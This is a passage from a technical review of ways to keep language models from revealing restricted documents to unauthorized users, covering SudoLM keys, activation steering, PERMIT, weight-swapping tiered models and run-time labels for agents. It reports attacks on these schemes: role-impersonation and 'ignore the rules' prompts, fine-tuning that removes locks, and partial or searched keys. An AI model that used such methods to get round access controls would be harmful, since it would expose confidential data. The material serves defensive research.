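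Their method looks for a set of documents and a set of people such that every person may read every document. One way to choose the sets is to maximize the number of documents multiplied by the number of people. Suppose 300 engineers may read the 100 files in repository A, 40 of them may also read the 1,000 files in repository B, and 35 of those 40 may also read the 1,000 files in repository C. Training on A alone scores 30,000, training on A and B scores 44,000, and training on all three scores 73,500. The rule therefore selects all three repositories, and 265 of the 300 engineers can't use the model.

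Finding the best choice is computationally hard in general, so Bhatt and colleagues try each of the company's existing access lists and keep the best result. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own documents. This approach suits a department whose members share most of their permissions. Engineers with access to many different combinations of repositories would need either many models or separate modules.

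### Teaching a model to ask for a key

Other methods leave restricted knowledge in weights that all users share and try to control when the model reveals it. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Authorized users put a secret key of ten random tokens in the system prompt, the part of the prompt that holds general instructions. Training applies direct preference optimization to restricted questions with and without the key, which makes the model more likely to answer when the key is present and to refuse when it is absent.

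In one test, the restricted knowledge was medicine, and the models chose correctly between answering and refusing at least 99.7% of the time. Another test used facts about invented authors, with accuracies of 94.8% to 98.1%. These figures make the protection look stronger than it is, because they appear to come from a test with 4,000 questions that the model should answer and only 400 that it should refuse. The published precision and recall imply that the three models answered about 5, 43 and 69 of those 400 questions without the key, or 1% to 17%.

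Liu and colleagues tested only attacks that guess keys. The models refused every time, but an attacker with the weights doesn't need the key. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on a few examples recovered abilities that a password was supposed to lock. SudoLM also has only two access levels, so it could not handle the code assistant's many combinations of repositories.

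### Steering the internal vectors

Steering changes a model's internal vectors while it writes an answer and leaves its weights alone. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, start with sample questions for each department of a company. They average the vectors that these questions produce in a few middle layers, which gives each department an "anchor". For a new question, the system measures how far the vectors are from the user's own anchor. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the system refuses. In between, the system changes each vector h to

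h + α(c_own − h) − β Σ(c_other − h),

where c_own is the user's anchor and the sum covers the anchors of departments closed to that user. With the published settings, α = 0.6 and β = 0.02, the main effect is a pull toward the user's own anchor. In one dimension, with h at 4, the user's anchor at 0 and one other anchor at 10, the new value is 4 − 2.4 − 0.12 = 1.48.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 11,000 synthetic questions about five departments. Prompts in which the user pretended to have another role succeeded about 90% of the time without protection, 28% to 31% with access rules in the prompt, and 8% to 10% with steering. Steering made answers 10% to 25% slower.

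An attack that works one time in twelve still works far too often for a closed repository. The models also weren't trained on restricted data, so they had none to reveal. The main measure of violations counted terms that belonged to other departments, so the test is better evidence of control over what the models talk about than of protection for the knowledge in their weights. Zhang and colleagues expect difficulties when departments legitimately share information, and they did not test multi-turn conversations.

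In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on prompts that contained restricted text. The model received a hospital document, a question, and one of four permission levels for the user's role. PERMIT learns a small set of directions in which permissions change the model's internal vectors, then learns a correction along those directions for each permission. This increases the model's parameter count by about 0.002%.

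| Model and method | Answers that leaked restricted information | F1 score for permitted information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rules | 96.8% | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no rules | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rules in the prompt | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PERMIT | 2.5% | 0.804 |

When users told the Llama model to ignore the rules or claimed to be administrators, PERMIT leaked in 1.0% of cases, compared with 14.0% when the rules were in the prompt. Sun and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee and recommend adding the method to existing access controls.

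The safest way to handle a restricted field is to leave it out of the prompt. If a record stores the patient's address separately, an ordinary program can delete it before the record reaches the model, and no prompt can then recover it. PERMIT is more useful for free text in which permitted and restricted details are hard to separate.

### Hiding abilities in open weights

El Feghali and colleagues want to publish a model's weights in full while reserving some abilities for authorized users. They object that modular systems such as AdapterSwap and FlexOlmo require extra trained parameters for each access level. If a developer withholds those parameters, the model is no longer fully open, and distributing them securely becomes harder as the number of models and access levels grows. Combining adapters also makes the servers more complex.

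In tiered language models, the key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges two attention heads or two neurons in different layers. The swaps involve about 5% of the parameters. Users without the key run the model as published. An authorized user makes the swaps, which rearrange the same parameters into a different model with the private abilities.

Training has two stages:

1. The developer trains both arrangements on public text. The swappable parameters learn only from the keyed arrangement, so the public one comes to depend on them less.
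2. The developer trains only the swappable parameters on private data, using the keyed arrangement. A penalty discourages changes in the public model's predictions.

In the first stage, updating both arrangements at every step would double the compute needed for training. Updating the keyed arrangement only every twentieth step adds about 5%. The public model also needs about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model.

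The keyed model with 650 million parameters learned Spanish, while the public model did not improve at it. A model with 180 million parameters memorized 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. El Feghali and colleagues tried three attacks on the biographies. Fine-tuning the public model on half of the biographies recovered none of the others. Applying random parts of the key gave almost no correct answers until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps. Examining the sizes of the weights partly revealed which parameters were swappable, but not how to swap them.

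These attacks leave important gaps. Half of a set of unrelated biographies reveals nothing about the other half, but a little virology text might help restore a broader skill. An attacker could also search for the swaps step by step. Because the keyed model predicts ordinary English well, the loss on English text might show whether a group of guesses is right. El Feghali and colleagues did not test such a search, and they offer no cryptographic proof.

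Their argument about size is also weaker than it first appears. For a model with 100 billion parameters, they estimate 266 kilobytes for a key and 1.9 gigabytes for a comparable LoRA adapter. But the model takes up about 200 gigabytes, so anyone who can download it can also download the adapter. More importantly, a developer who withholds an adapter publishes nothing trained on the private data. Every copy of a tiered model is influenced by that data, and the developer can't recall the copies if someone finds the key or a better attack.

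The public model does not satisfy non-interference either, because private training changes parameters that it also uses. The method's access levels are ordered, and each key includes the access of every key below it. This works for increasing levels of clearance, but not when one engineer may read A and C while a colleague may read B and C.

### Labels for agents at run time

An agent is a model that uses tools, for example to read files or send email. A surrounding program can control information flow by labelling each input and tool result with the people who may see it, much as Wutschitz and colleagues propose for machine-learning systems in general. If an agent reads one file open to Alice and Bob and another open to Alice and Carol, only Alice may see the answer, so the program stops the agent from emailing it to Bob. The program doesn't have to track how the model used the files, because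 it treats the answer as if it depends on all of them. The weights also affect every answer, but if the model was trained on all repositories, label creep would make a label for the weights too strict to be useful. If the program ignores the weights, the agent can repeat code it learned from repository B in training, even when no file from B is in the prompt. With separate modules, the program could combine the labels of the loaded adapters with those of the files.

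### Comparison

The table compares these methods with modular training and differential privacy. The exact guarantees require correct labels and a base model that was never trained on closed data.

| Method | Guarantee | Granularity | Main cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval under access rules | Exact, if the search uses no closed data | One document | Longer prompts and slower answers | The search misses relevant material, or users copy text they should only query |
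| One model for people who share access | Exact | A set of documents and its readers | Retraining when access changes | Leaves out useful documents or many people |
| Separately trained modules | Exact, if routing and aggregation use no closed data | One domain | A training run for each domain | Modules often work badly together |
| Modules trained together, as in GRAM | None, but close to data filtering in tests | One domain | Training a new model from the start | Restricted data influences the shared weights |
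| Differential privacy | A limit on influence | One record or a group | Lower accuracy | Weak protection for large domains, and authorized users also lose information |
| Key in the prompt, as in SudoLM | None | Two access levels | Additional fine-tuning | Fine-tuning can remove the lock |
| Steering | None | A role or permission level | Up to 25% more time | Some attacks still succeed |
| Key that rearranges the weights | None | A ladder of access levels | Training a new model from the start | A leaked key or better attack unlocks every copy |
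| Run-time labels for agents | Exact for labelled inputs, if the program checks every output | One input or tool result | Labels become too strict | Does not cover what the weights learned |
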